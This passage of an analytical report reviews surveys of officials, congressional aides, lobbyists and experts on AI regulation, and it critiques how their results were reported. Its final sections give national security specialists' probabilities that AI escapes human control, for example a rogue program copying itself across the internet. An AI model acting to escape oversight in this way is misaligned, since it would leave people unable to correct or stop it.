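Republican and Democratic officials differed significantly on only two of the 17 expected effects of AI in the survey, with Republicans somewhat more pessimistic about physical health and quality of life. Officials from both parties may therefore fear job losses, but only the Democrats are likely to favor higher taxes or a basic income in response.

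### Which answers moved

Support for regulation in general clearly rose. It went up 18 points overall, 25 points among Republicans (from 43 to 68 percent) and 9 points among Democrats (from 75 to 84 percent). If each wave were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about 6 points for the overall rise and about 8 points for the rise in each party.

Democrats' scores rose by 0.37 points on the five-point scale (95 percent interval 0.18 to 0.57, p = 0.003), and the same regression implies a rise of about 0.66 points for Republicans. Republicans' scores probably rose more than Democrats', but the difference was just short of statistical significance, so it is less certain than the overall rise.

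Support did not change significantly for any specific policy. Officials may have become more favorable to regulation in general without changing their minds about any particular rule, but the samples were also too small to rule out sizeable changes. For parole and sentencing, for example, the interval runs from a slight fall in support to a rise nearly twice as large as the rise for regulation in general.

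Expectations about the effects of AI are the hardest results to interpret, because they depend on how "don't know" answers are treated. Hatz and colleagues first counted these answers as neutral, then reran the analysis with imputed answers. In the table below, a plus sign means that officials came to expect more of something or an improvement in it. The figures are again for Democrats, and the regressions showed no significant difference between the parties in how much their expectations changed. Bold marks the changes that remained significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

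| Expected effect | Change with "don't know" as neutral | Change with "don't know" imputed |
|---|---|---|
| Local jobs | −0.31 (−0.54 to −0.09) | **−0.39 (−0.63 to −0.15)** |
| Quality of life | −0.27 (−0.49 to −0.06) | **−0.39 (−0.64 to −0.15)** |
| US economy | −0.27 (−0.48 to −0.06) | **−0.38 (−0.63 to −0.13)** |
| Misinformation | +0.30 (0.06 to 0.54) | **+0.35 (0.10 to 0.59)** |
| Strength of US democracy | −0.28 (−0.50 to −0.07) | **−0.34 (−0.58 to −0.09)** |
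| Local incomes | −0.30 (−0.52 to −0.07) | −0.36 (−0.62 to −0.09) |
| Mental health | −0.22 (−0.44 to 0.00) | −0.29 (−0.53 to −0.05) |
| Probability of great power war | +0.11 (−0.08 to 0.30) | +0.28 (0.07 to 0.50) |
| Physical health | −0.16 (−0.37 to 0.05) | −0.26 (−0.50 to −0.02) |
| Bias and discrimination | +0.19 (−0.03 to 0.42) | +0.25 (−0.03 to 0.52) |
| Number of conflicts | +0.11 (−0.09 to 0.30) | +0.21 (−0.02 to 0.43) |
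| Data privacy and security | −0.08 (−0.33 to 0.17) | −0.19 (−0.46 to 0.07) |
| Political polarisation | +0.14 (−0.08 to 0.35) | +0.17 (−0.06 to 0.39) |
| Inequality | +0.07 (−0.16 to 0.29) | +0.11 (−0.14 to 0.36) |
| US innovation | 0.00 (−0.22 to 0.22) | −0.05 (−0.29 to 0.19) |
| Surveillance | −0.01 (−0.20 to 0.19) | +0.03 (−0.16 to 0.22) |
| Transport and infrastructure | +0.09 (−0.10 to 0.29) | +0.01 (−0.21 to 0.23) |

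The correction matters because Hatz and colleagues estimated more than 200 coefficients, and about ten would look significant by chance even if nothing had changed. The correction also makes real changes easier to miss. Six intervals in the first column exclude zero, but none of those changes remained significant after the correction, so Hatz and colleagues conclude that expectations stayed stable after ChatGPT's release.

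Calling officials' views "stable" is probably too strong. Fourteen of the 17 estimates in the first column point towards a gloomier view. The estimates are not independent, since the same people answered several questions, but they fit a modest shift towards pessimism better than no shift. Counting "don't know" as neutral treats people with no opinion as if they expected no effect, which tends to shrink any change. Imputation has the opposite weakness, because it assigns opinions to people who said they had none. Officials probably became more worried about jobs, misinformation and democracy, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that support for regulation rose.

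### Why a change in the group is not a change in a person

The two samples contained different officials, so support could have risen without anyone changing their mind. Successors with different views may have replaced some officials, or a different kind of official may have chosen to answer in 2023.

Turnover alone is an unlikely explanation. Even if every departing official did not support regulation and every successor did, at least 18 percent of officials would have had to leave within a year to produce an 18-point rise. The party mix cannot explain the rise either, because the 2023 sample was slightly more Republican (59 percent, up from 55), which should have lowered support by about a point. A change in who chose to respond is harder to rule out. For example, nearly three in ten of the 2023 respondents have no recorded gender, so even simple comparisons between the two samples are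 incomplete.

Most of the rise therefore probably came from officials who changed their minds, but nobody can say how many did. For example, 18 in every 100 may have come to support regulation while none turned against it, or 30 may have come to support it while 12 turned against it. Only a panel survey, which questions the same people each time, could distinguish between these possibilities or show which kinds of officials changed their minds.

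### Was it ChatGPT?

By the second wave, ChatGPT had been available to all officials for about six months, so there was no unexposed comparison group. The waves were also a year apart, and support may have started rising before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Hatz and colleagues kept the questions the same, so they did not ask in 2023 whether officials had used ChatGPT. Asking would at least have allowed a comparison between users and non-users.

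Other AI developments took place in the same months. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. In May, during the second survey wave, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that AI needed regulation. State legislatures took up many more AI bills that year, and public worry about AI was growing.

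Hatz and colleagues also link the rise to President Biden's executive order on AI, but he signed it in October 2023, after the second wave had closed, so it cannot have been a cause.

Several of these events might never have happened, or might have drawn much less attention, without ChatGPT. It could therefore have changed the views even of officials who never tried it, through the political debate that followed. Expectations seem to have worsened most on jobs, misinformation and the economy. Software that writes fluent text could plausibly raise these worries, but they were also common themes in news coverage of AI, so it is unclear whether officials were reacting to ChatGPT itself or to the debate around it.

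### Using the 2023 answers at the end of 2026

Hatz and colleagues published the study in PLOS ONE in October 2025 but reported only the 2022 and 2023 waves. They mention no later wave, though one may exist, and recommend that future studies track policymakers over time.

Smaller surveys suggest that many local officials have since begun using AI at work. Tech Policy Press' *AI reached local governments before policy did* describes a survey in which two-thirds of local government respondents used generative AI for work at least monthly, and more than a quarter used free personal accounts for work tasks. Most had no policy on generative AI. The respondents were not a national sample.

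*New Research*, a summary from the New York State Association of Counties (NYSAC), describes a survey by two Syracuse University researchers of 52 officials from the state's towns, villages and cities. A third reported that their municipality already used AI tools such as chatbots. Officials were most comfortable with internal uses and with AI that gives residents information. Neither survey repeated Hatz and colleagues' questions, so neither can be used to extend the trend.

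Local officials' 2023 expectation that they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years is probably the most outdated finding, since a local government whose staff use chatbots already has to decide what to allow. The 74 percent figure is also a poor estimate of support for regulation today. Support rose by 18 points in a year, so opinion was not settled, and the federal dispute over state AI laws has since given Republican and Democratic officials new reasons to disagree.

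The party gaps over taxes, wage subsidies and basic income are more likely to have lasted, because they come from older disagreements about the role of government. Concern about surveillance and misinformation was high in both parties and probably still is, though no later national survey of local officials in these sources confirms it.

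## What do legislative staff and policy analysts say?

Large majorities of surveyed congressional aides want government to regulate AI, but very few expect Congress to pass a law soon. Many aides also want the states to keep a role, while Washington's lobbyists and think-tank leaders mostly prefer rules from Congress. The evidence on aides is weaker than the headlines suggest, because the most striking figures come from surveys with no published sample size.

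### Should government or industry regulate AI?

In one Capitol Pulse survey of congressional aides, 86 percent chose the federal government over private industry as the first regulator of AI, according to HillFaith. That included 77 percent of Republican aides and 96 percent of Democratic aides. The rest in each party chose private industry.

Those shares add up to 100 percent in each party, so respondents apparently had only two options. An aide who wanted Congress to set the goals and companies to write the technical standards would have had to pick one. The result shows that few aides wanted to leave AI to industry, but not how strict they thought the rules should be or whether they wanted a new law rather than regulation by existing federal agencies.

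Policy and communications staff preferred private industry at about the same rate as respondents overall. HillFaith saw a possible opening for industry in these two groups because 15 percent of policy staff and 14 percent of communications staff preferred it. But if 86 percent of all respondents chose the government, then 14 percent chose industry.

HillFaith did not publish the full question or the sample size. If CNCT had drawn aides at random, the margin of error around 86 percent would be about 10 points with 50 respondents and about 3 points with 500.

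It is also unclear how senior the respondents were. PR Newswire's *80 Percent of Hill Aides Say Keep the Senate Filibuster* (2025), a press release about another Capitol Pulse survey, describes that survey's respondents as senior staff, but HillFaith has also reported Capitol Pulse answers from junior policy aides. Seniority matters because a chief of staff has far more influence than a junior aide over what a member does about AI, even though both may know little about it.

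### Is 86 percent the right total?

HillFaith describes the 86 percent both as the average of the two party figures and as the share of "all responding staffers". These are the same number only if equal numbers of Republican and Democratic aides responded.

The plain average of the party figures, 77 and 96, is 86.5, and rounding in those figures could easily account for the total of 86. Two other Capitol Pulse totals also match a plain average of the parties.

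| Capitol Pulse question | Republican aides | Democratic aides | Plain average | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government, not industry, should regulate AI | 77% | 96% | 86.5% | 86% |
| Oppose government ownership stakes in AI companies | 54% | 72% | 63% | 63% |
| Keep the Senate filibuster | 82% | 77% | 79.5% | 80% |

The published figures don't show whether CNCT recruited equal numbers from each party, weighted the parties equally, or averaged the two percentages.

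An unweighted average of the groups' percentages misleads when the groups differ in both size and answers. If 90 Democratic aides and 10 Republican aides had answered, about 94 percent of respondents would have chosen the federal government, not 86 percent. The unweighted average might still be the better estimate for Congress as a whole, where the parties have similar numbers of offices, but half of it would depend on the answers of ten Republicans. In a legislature with four Republican aides for every Democratic aide, the same party figures would give a true total of about 81 percent.

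The age figures raise further doubt about the 86 percent total. HillFaith reported that 88 percent of aides over 30 and 94 percent of younger aides chose the federal government. If those two groups include every respondent, the total must be between 88 and 94 percent.

Democrats may have made up roughly 58 percent or more of the sample, which would raise the true share to 88 percent while leaving the party average at 86. But the Senate and House figures, 93 and 84 percent, fit a total of 86 percent if a little over a fifth of respondents worked in the Senate, which is realistic. HillFaith may therefore have misprinted an age figure, or some respondents may not have given their age.

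The main finding holds whatever the mix of parties, because between 77 and 96 percent of respondents must have preferred federal regulation to leaving AI to industry. It is uncertain how well those respondents represent congressional aides as a whole.

Aides who want government to regulate AI don't necessarily want it to do more in other ways. HillFaith reported that 67 percent of Democratic aides in the survey on ownership stakes strongly opposed government stakes in AI companies, compared with 30 percent of Republican aides. HillFaith found this surprising, given the Democrats' record of favouring a larger federal government. Democratic aides may have been thinking of the Trump administration, which would have controlled the stakes.

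### Federal rules, state rules or both

HillFaith reported that in another Capitol Pulse survey, 57 percent of aides supported a reasonable combination of federal and state regulation of AI, while 37 percent wanted federal regulation only. Three percent wanted only state regulation, and another 3 percent wanted the president to regulate AI by executive order.

The survey probably took place in the winter of 2025–26. The Institute for Family Studies publicised the result on 3 February 2026, and HillFaith's article links to its story about the filibuster survey, whose results came out in late November 2025. HillFaith did not publish this survey's method either.

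Republican and Democratic aides gave almost the same answer, at 57.5 and 57 percent, so how CNCT combined the parties makes no difference here. HillFaith also called support consistent across gender, but its own figures suggest otherwise. Seventy-seven percent of Republican women favoured a mix, so the share of Republican men who did must have been below 57.5 percent. If women were a third of the Republican respondents, only about 48 percent of the men favoured it. Without the sample size, it is unclear whether that gap is meaningful, since 77 percent could be 10 of 13 women.

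The 57 percent figure is evidence that aides oppose a federal law forbidding states to regulate AI at all, since an aide who wants both levels of government to make rules can hardly support such a ban. But Congress could also preempt state laws in part, and the published answer options don't separate aides who would accept this from those who would reject it.

For example, a federal law could set a minimum standard and let states go further. It could also set a single national standard for the most powerful AI models while leaving states to regulate AI in hiring, schools and policing. Both arrangements combine federal and state rules, but the second would override some state laws.

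Partial preemption has since been proposed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in June that the White House was negotiating to override some state AI laws in exchange for supporting congressional priorities, including bills on children's online safety and deepfakes. In the House, a bipartisan group led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would also override some state laws, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. An aide in the 57 percent could consistently support or oppose either plan.

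The 37 percent are just as hard to interpret. HillFaith identifies them with President Trump's approach, but a Democratic aide might want only federal rules because she expects them to be stricter than most states' laws. The Institute for Family Studies presented the 57 percent as support for a "decentralized approach", which goes further than the wording HillFaith reported. That reading supports the institute's own position, since it had argued against federal preemption in its *Poll*.

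The word "reasonable", if CNCT used it in the question, probably also led more respondents to choose the mixed option, because none of the other options was described so favorably.

Washington's lobbyists and policy experts gave a very different answer in March 2026, when LSG surveyed 187 senior figures from companies, lobbying firms, trade associations, non-profits and think tanks for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass K Street* (2026).

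| Who should regulate AI? | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primarily Congress, at the federal level | 71% | 60% | 79% |
| Federal and state authorities equally | 26% | 36% | 19% |
| Primarily the states | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Nobody | 2% | 1% | 2% |

K Street lobbyists and congressional aides probably do disagree to some extent, because many lobbyists represent companies that operate across the country and would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. But some of the difference could come from how the two surveys worded their questions. A respondent who wanted Congress to lead and states to fill the gaps could have chosen "primarily" federal regulation in the K Street survey and a "combination" in Capitol Pulse. Comparing 71 percent with 37 percent may therefore exaggerate the disagreement.

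The K Street survey is one of the few recent polls to include think-tank leaders, but it doesn't report their answers separately. If lobbyists greatly outnumber think-tank leaders in the sample, the 71 percent figure might not reflect analysts' views.

### What senior staff report and expect

Punchbowl News and LSG also occasionally ask senior congressional aides about AI in *The Canvass*. These respondents are much more experienced than the average aide. In Punchbowl News' November 2025 poll, about half had worked in Congress for ten years or more. Chiefs of staff made up 37 percent of respondents, communications directors 23 percent, and legislative directors or their deputies, who would oversee the drafting of an AI bill, only 13 percent.

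Aides volunteer for these polls. Punchbowl News (2025) invites senior staffers to sign up for its "Canvass pool", so the respondents are likely to be readers who follow congressional news closely.

*The Canvass* also often asks aides about their bosses' views rather than their own. In a 2023 poll, 63 percent of aides told Punchbowl News that the member they worked for thought it important for that Congress to prioritise legislation on AI risks. Fourteen percent said their member thought it unimportant, and 23 percent said neither or did not know. Among aides in Democratic offices, 71 percent answered "important", compared with 55 percent in Republican offices.

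Chiefs of staff usually know their members' priorities, so their answers are useful evidence about Congress, though some may be guesses. Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* has the same problem, because it reports what most lawmakers want from their aides' answers.

Few aides expected legislation to pass, even when their members wanted it. The next table shows the share of aides who thought each measure was likely to become law.

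| Poll | Measure | All | Democratic aides | Republican aides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI regulation, that year | 13% | 16% | 11% |
| February 2024 | AI regulation, in 2024 | 14% | 15% | 12% |
| November 2025 | Preemption of state AI rules, in 2026 | 25% | 11% | 38% |
| April 2026 | Federal AI framework, before the current Congress ends | 11% | 5% | 18% |

These are forecasts, and an aide who wants a law may still expect it not to pass. In the 2023 poll, 63 percent of aides said their member thought AI legislation was important, but only 13 percent expected AI regulation to pass that year. The forecasts for 2023 and 2024 were accurate, since no comprehensive AI law passed in either year.

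The November 2025 and April 2026 polls asked different questions, so the drop from 25 to 11 percent does not show that aides lost hope of preemption. Congress could override state laws without creating a federal framework, for instance by adding a short ban to a defence bill. In both polls, Republican aides were more hopeful than Democratic ones. Republicans controlled Congress, but Republican aides may also have found it easier to believe in an outcome they wanted.

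In Punchbowl News's April 2026 results, 43 percent of aides expected Congress to pass protections for children online, nearly four times the share who expected an AI framework. The White House's later attempt to combine the two in one deal makes political sense because children's safety looked much more likely to attract enough votes.

Staff also increasingly consult AI while forming their opinions. In a survey by the firm Penta Group of 2,060 senior staffers in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, 27 percent said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The sample is far larger than that of *The Canvass*, but these figures don't measure whether staff want to regulate AI.

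### Tech policy professionals in 2021

The broadest survey of policy experts, Clifford Chance's *Our Relationship with AI* (2021), is now five years old. Between 24 June and 9 July 2021, YouGov surveyed 1,023 people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany from a standing panel of "tech policy influencers" that it runs with the advisory firm Milltown Partners. Only the 639 who said they had a specific interest in AI answered the AI questions.

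The panel included civil servants, elected politicians, party staff, think-tank experts, academics, campaigners, consultants and employees of technology companies. Clifford Chance did not publish how many came from each profession or country, so the overall percentages could depend heavily on the mix, and a figure for "elected politicians" could be based on very few people.

Most respondents expected AI to benefit society, but large majorities also supported new legal duties for companies that use it. Sixty-six percent expected AI to do more good than harm, while 22 percent expected more harm. Seventy-six percent of elected politicians were positive, compared with 65 percent of think-tank respondents.

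| Proposed legal requirement | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Register high-risk AI systems in a government or EU database | 85% | 5% |
| Explain in plain terms how and why a company uses an AI system | 85% | 4% |
| Tell people when they are interacting with an AI system | 82% | 6% |
| Audit organisations that use AI | 61% | 19% |
| Regulate the datasets used to train AI | 57% | 23% |

Disclosure was more popular than inspection, perhaps because telling people about an AI system usually costs less than having it audited. Respondents also wanted stricter rules where mistakes could do more damage. Seventy percent favoured strong regulation of AI in defence and national security, and 68 percent in policing, but fewer than a third favoured it for consumer products such as voice assistants.

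Respondents agreed less about the overall approach. Sixty-two percent thought separate rules for each industry would be effective, 56 percent thought a comprehensive framework for high-risk uses would be, and 46 percent thought companies' internal governance would be. They could call several approaches effective, so these figures do not show which one they preferred.

Many doubted that regulation would work. Sixty-seven percent agreed that companies would find ways around the rules, and only 33 percent thought countries were likely to get AI regulation right. Support for regulation in this survey therefore came with doubts about regulators, much as British MPs in 2023 wanted caution but had little faith in the bodies responsible for it.

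The countries differed most over what laws could achieve. In France, 55 percent of respondents thought new laws would be effective against job losses from automation, compared with 44 percent in Germany, 29 percent in the United States and 23 percent in Britain. Fifty-two percent in both France and Germany agreed that gaining an advantage in AI mattered more than addressing its harms, compared with 29 percent in Britain and 21 percent in the United States.

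Clifford Chance concluded that few respondents saw a real trade-off between regulation and innovation, because only 31 percent expected rules so prescriptive that they would harm innovation. But 44 percent agreed that countries that avoided over-regulating AI would grow faster, and only 26 percent disagreed. That statement is easy to agree with, because "over-regulate" already means regulating too much. Still, the answers suggest that many respondents thought regulation could slow growth but did not expect lawmakers to go that far.

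YouGov also asked how significant an impact AI would have through "existential risk posed by humans losing control". Seventy percent answered significant or moderate, and 26 percent said minimal or none. Respondents rated autonomous weapons and privacy higher, at 87 percent each. The answers do not measure how likely respondents thought extinction was. Some respondents were probably rating how seriously they took the subject, since human extinction would not be a "moderate" impact.

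Clifford Chance, a law firm, and Milltown Partners advise companies on regulation, and the report recommends that businesses help shape the rules early. The finding that new rules were coming but their form was undecided suited that advice. The finding was also plausible in 2021, when the EU's AI Act was a draft and ChatGPT did not exist. The survey is best used as a record of that period, since many respondents were judging proposals that governments have since adopted, changed or dropped.

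### AGI governance experts in 2023

For a smaller survey, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The survey asked what the leading AI companies should do as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed humans at most intellectual tasks.

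Respondents rated 50 statements about good practice for AI companies and, on average, agreed with each one. Fifty of the 51 respondents (98%) agreed that the companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders audit it, restrict how people use it, and hire people to attack it in search of weaknesses.

The 55 percent response rate was very high for an elite survey, but Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite, so the results describe a selected group of specialists. Some worked for the companies in question and were not policy professionals in the usual sense. Agreement with every statement also makes it hard to tell which measures the experts would give up if they had to choose.

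Agreeing that a company should allow audits also does not mean supporting a law that requires them. An employee of an AI company might favour voluntary audits but oppose giving a regulator the power to order them. The survey shows that specialists agreed on many precautions six months after ChatGPT appeared, but it does not show how many of these they wanted governments to enforce.

Newer surveys don't fill that gap. The K Street poll of March 2026 was about who should regulate AI, not which precautions the law should require. The Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 survey covered national security specialists rather than AI governance experts in general.

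## How likely do policy professionals think an AI catastrophe is?

Only one survey appears to have asked policy professionals for probabilities of an AI disaster. The Institute for Security and Technology ran it from 30 April to 15 July 2026, with 111 US national security specialists. Half of the respondents saw at least a 33 percent chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Respondents thought mass death much less likely. Forty percent saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing 10 million or more people by 2050, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent.

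### Who answered, and why IST asked them

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) announced the AI Risk Barometer project in October 2025, with the Future of Life Institute as funder and partner. One aim was to learn how much risk policymakers would accept in return for AI's benefits, according to *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project in partnership with the Future of Life Institute* (2025). The plan already included superintelligence and loss of control, two of the funder's main concerns.

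The idea of asking for a number comes from 1942, when the physicist Arthur Compton had to judge how likely an atomic explosion was to ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and whether the work should continue at that risk. In their foreword to the report, Shanahan and Reiner write that IST wanted a "Compton Constant" for AI, to show how officials weigh the risk of losing control of it against its benefits.

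IST recruited 111 people through its professional network. Sixteen of them answered in an interview, where people may give more socially acceptable answers than they would in private. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues doubt that this changed the overall results.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and skilled forecasters about future events, advised on the questions, and two of its staff co-wrote the report. One of them, Bridget Williams, said FRI had previously found this group "very difficult to reach" (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

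The respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and former directors at the National Security Council. Those who had served in government had a median of ten years' service. Of that group, 47 percent had worked at the Department of Defense, 36 percent at the State Department and 17 percent in or for Congress.

The respondents also probably knew far more about AI than most of their colleagues. Fifty-five percent named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise, and 85 percent worked on AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. An ordinary diplomat or colonel may never have thought about losing control of AI, so these answers are a poor guide to what the wider national security workforce believes.

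### When they expect AGI

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked each respondent for the years by which AGI had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving. They defined "AGI-like" systems as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains.

The median best guess for when AGI would arrive was 2032. Sixty-three percent of respondents expected AGI by that year and 80 percent by 2035. The median year for a 90 percent chance of AGI was 2040, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

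Respondents expected artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains, to arrive about five years after AGI, with a median date of 2038. Eighty-one percent expected the step from AGI to ASI to take ten years or less, though 20 people said it would never happen. The 81 percent may be a share of only those who gave a date. If it is a share of all respondents, nearly everyone other than those 20 must have expected ASI within ten years of AGI.

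Nineteen of the 111 respondents gave dates in an impossible order, such as an earlier year for a 90 percent chance than for a 50 percent chance. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues corrected the two responses in which the dates were reversed and kept only the middle date from the other 17.

These errors barely affect the median, but they suggest that about one respondent in six struggled with the format or rushed. The check on the other probability questions was mainly for numbers outside 0 to 100, so it could not have caught similar confusion there.

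A few respondents rejected the exercise. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy", and others suspected companies of changing the definition to attract investors.

### Losing control of AI

The survey covered three kinds of disaster, each over a different period.

| Event | Period | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | Median 33%; 87% of respondents gave at least 10% |
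| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people | By 2050 | 40% of respondents gave at least 5%; 26% gave at least 10% |
| AI causes human extinction | Within 50 years | A majority gave less than 1% |

Respondents disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent and clustered towards the two ends of that range, so few people may have thought the chance was about a third.

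The Institute for Security and Technology misreported this result in its press release, writing that 33 percent of respondents expected a loss of control within ten years. The 33 percent was the median probability respondents gave, which means that half of them gave 33 percent or more.

In the published figures, at least a quarter of respondents gave a probability of 75 percent or more, and no more than half gave one above 33 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent must therefore have thought loss of control more likely than not, so the press release could be close to the truth by accident. The web page on which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published the report repeats the mistake.

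According to Mauro, Tkeshelashvili went further at the launch and called respondents "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although half of them had put the chance at one in three or less. By contrast, the headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, matches the data. In the survey, 87 percent of the 111 respondents, which would be about 97 people, put the risk of losing control at 10 percent or more.

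It is less clear what respondents thought they were predicting. The press release describes AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", but the report mentions only AI operating outside human control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not print the questionnaire, so it is uncertain how prominent the condition that control could not be regained was. A respondent who overlooked it could have counted a loss of control that engineers reversed the next day.

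The answers on control and on catastrophe are also hard to reconcile. A person who sees a one-in-three chance of permanently losing control of AI by 2036 would seem to have good reason to fear mass death by 2050, but most respondents gave lower figures for a catastrophe, typically from 1 to just under 5 percent.

These answers are consistent, because a loss of control need not kill anybody. Respondents may have pictured a rogue program copying itself across the internet while engineers try to stop it, but many seem to have had something slower in mind. Thirty-nine percent ranked humans gradually ceding agency to AI among the top three threats to national security, and one respondent worried about no longer understanding what people had outsourced to AI. The question format may also have affected the answers, since respondents could enter any number for loss of control but chose a range for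 catastrophe.

Respondents were also divided on whether reliable warning signs would appear before AGI, with 39 percent confident that they would and 39 percent sceptical. Several respondents said that the government has no process for turning a warning into a decision.

A smaller group of 42, mostly cybersecurity experts, considered whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None were highly confident, 28 percent were somewhat confident, and 48 percent said it would depend entirely on how the operators had set the system up.

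### How a catastrophe might happen

Most respondents worried first about what people would do with AI. Seventy-two percent ranked deliberate misuse by adversaries, such as making biological or cyber weapons, among the top three threats to US national security, and 51 percent chose automated disinformation. An AI system that does exactly what its users want could still help them engineer a pandemic that kills well over 10 million people, so a respondent could consistently give a high probability to catastrophe and a low one to losing control of AI.

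**Nuclear weapons.** The 42 people who answered the nuclear questions feared accidents more than attacks. Sixty-two percent put erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations among their top three risks, and the same share chose automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. Some described a false warning rushing leaders into a launch during a crisis. Half were concerned about the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, while 21 percent viewed it positively.

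**Biological weapons.** Only 25 people answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons. Thirty-three percent said AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop a bioweapon, 37 percent said it will within two to three years, and 12 percent thought it unlikely ever to. The percentages are consistent with 24 answers to this question, of which eight were "already", nine were two to three years and three were "unlikely ever".

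The Institute for Security and Technology correctly combined the first two answers in its press release, reporting that 70 percent expect a meaningful increase within three years. But readers could think all 70 percent were making a forecast, when almost half of them thought the increase had already happened.

At the launch event, Melissa Hopkins, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, misstated the figures. According to Mauro, she said that 70 percent thought AI already increases the risk and that another 33 percent expected it to within two to three years, which adds up to 103 percent. The 70 percent was the total for both groups, more than double the share who thought AI already increases the risk. She also said the level of agreement surprised her, because the people she talks to who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience agree much less. The wrong figure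 probably contributed to her surprise.

Of the same 25 people, 13 thought AI favours attackers, six saw a rough balance and three thought it favours defenders. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in a summary that only 12 percent think defence keeps pace, but the six who saw a balance presumably think so too, which would raise the figure to 36 percent.

Policy professionals who agreed that AI makes bioweapons more likely still disagreed about how dangerous those weapons would be. Most accepted that AI can already design pathogens. Some found this alarming, while others said that the hard part is growing, storing and spreading a pathogen.

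### How much risk is acceptable?

A person's expected risk is how likely she thinks a disaster is, and her acceptable risk is the highest likelihood she would accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces societies' limits on acceptable risk to the Cold War, when the first risk analyses of nuclear systems established standards for other dangerous technology, and notes that governments have not yet agreed on a limit for AI.

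Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked what chance of catastrophe society should tolerate for the wealth and power that leading in AI could bring. Thirty-five percent of respondents set the limit below 1 percent. Twenty-six percent set it at 5 percent or higher, including 12 percent who set it at 20 percent or higher. Another 24 percent were too uncertain to name a figure.

A limit of 20 percent would mean accepting up to a one-in-five chance of a disaster that kills at least 10 million people. Some respondents may accept that risk, perhaps because they think losing the AI race to China would be worse, while others may have misread the question.

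The survey's best-known result comes from comparing these answers with the estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe by 2050. Of the 56 people who gave a concrete answer to both questions, 61 percent put the risk at or above the level they found acceptable. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of people.

| Estimated risk compared with acceptable risk | Share of the 56 | People |
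|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

Counting the nine people in the middle row, who chose the same range both times, as "at" their limit turns a minority into a majority. Because respondents chose ranges rather than exact figures, it is impossible to know whether these nine people's estimates exceeded their limits. Someone who chose 1 to under 5 percent both times might expect a 1 percent risk and accept 4 percent, or the reverse. The share whose estimate exceeded their limit therefore lies between 45 and 61 percent.

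The answer ranges may also inflate the 61 percent figure. The most popular limit was "below 1 percent". If that was the lowest range, respondents who chose it could not put the risk in a lower one. Someone who would accept a 0.9 percent risk and expected a 0.01 percent risk would therefore count among the 61 percent.

Including "at" may be justified, because the report describes the limit both as the highest risk that society should accept and as a risk that would make pursuing AI leadership unacceptable. If respondents read the second description, a risk equal to the limit is already too high. The nine people would still be hard to place, because two answers in the same range may not be equal.

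Several descriptions overstate the result. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues introduce the figures in an appendix by saying that most experts place the risk above their threshold, but only 45 percent do. Elsewhere they write that most respondents think the risk "right now" exceeds their threshold, though the estimate covers the whole period before 2050. Shanahan and Reiner describe the finding as based on conversations with over 100 experts, but the calculation covers 56 people, and IST interviewed only 16.

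The Institute for Security and Technology did not say in its press release that only 56 people answered both questions, so a reader would assume that the 61 percent applies to all 111 respondents. The 34 people at or above their limit are 31 percent of the full sample, and the 25 above it are 23 percent. The web page by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues correctly reports the result as a share of those who answered both questions.

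The result could easily change if it included the respondents who named an acceptable level of risk but gave no usable estimate of the risk itself. If everyone answered the question about acceptable risk, up to 84 respondents named a limit, and as many as 28 of them gave no such estimate. People willing to put a number on both may have thought longer about catastrophe, which could make them more worried or less. Even for a random sample of 56, the margin of error would be about 13 points, so 61 percent would not clearly be a majority.

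No respondent told IST directly that the risk was too high. The researchers inferred it by comparing two answers, which is reasonable because people may avoid criticizing their own government's policy so strongly. But respondents were never shown the mismatch between the two answers. If they had been, some might have asked for slower AI development and others might have raised the limit.

### Speed or safety

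Respondents were roughly evenly split on whether to prioritise speed or safety in AI development. Thirty-eight percent chose a balanced approach, 32 percent favoured safety, and 29 percent favoured speed. Twelve percent of all respondents strongly favoured safety, and 2 percent strongly favoured speed.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the balance as slightly skewed towards caution. The three-point lead for safety amounts to about three people, although those who put safety first seem to hold their view more firmly.

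This result may be consistent with the 61 percent, though it looks milder. About 35 people favoured safety, and 34 put the risk at or above their limit. These could be nearly the same people, or the two groups could barely overlap. A cross-tabulation of the two questions would show how much they overlap, and would be among the more useful things IST could still publish.

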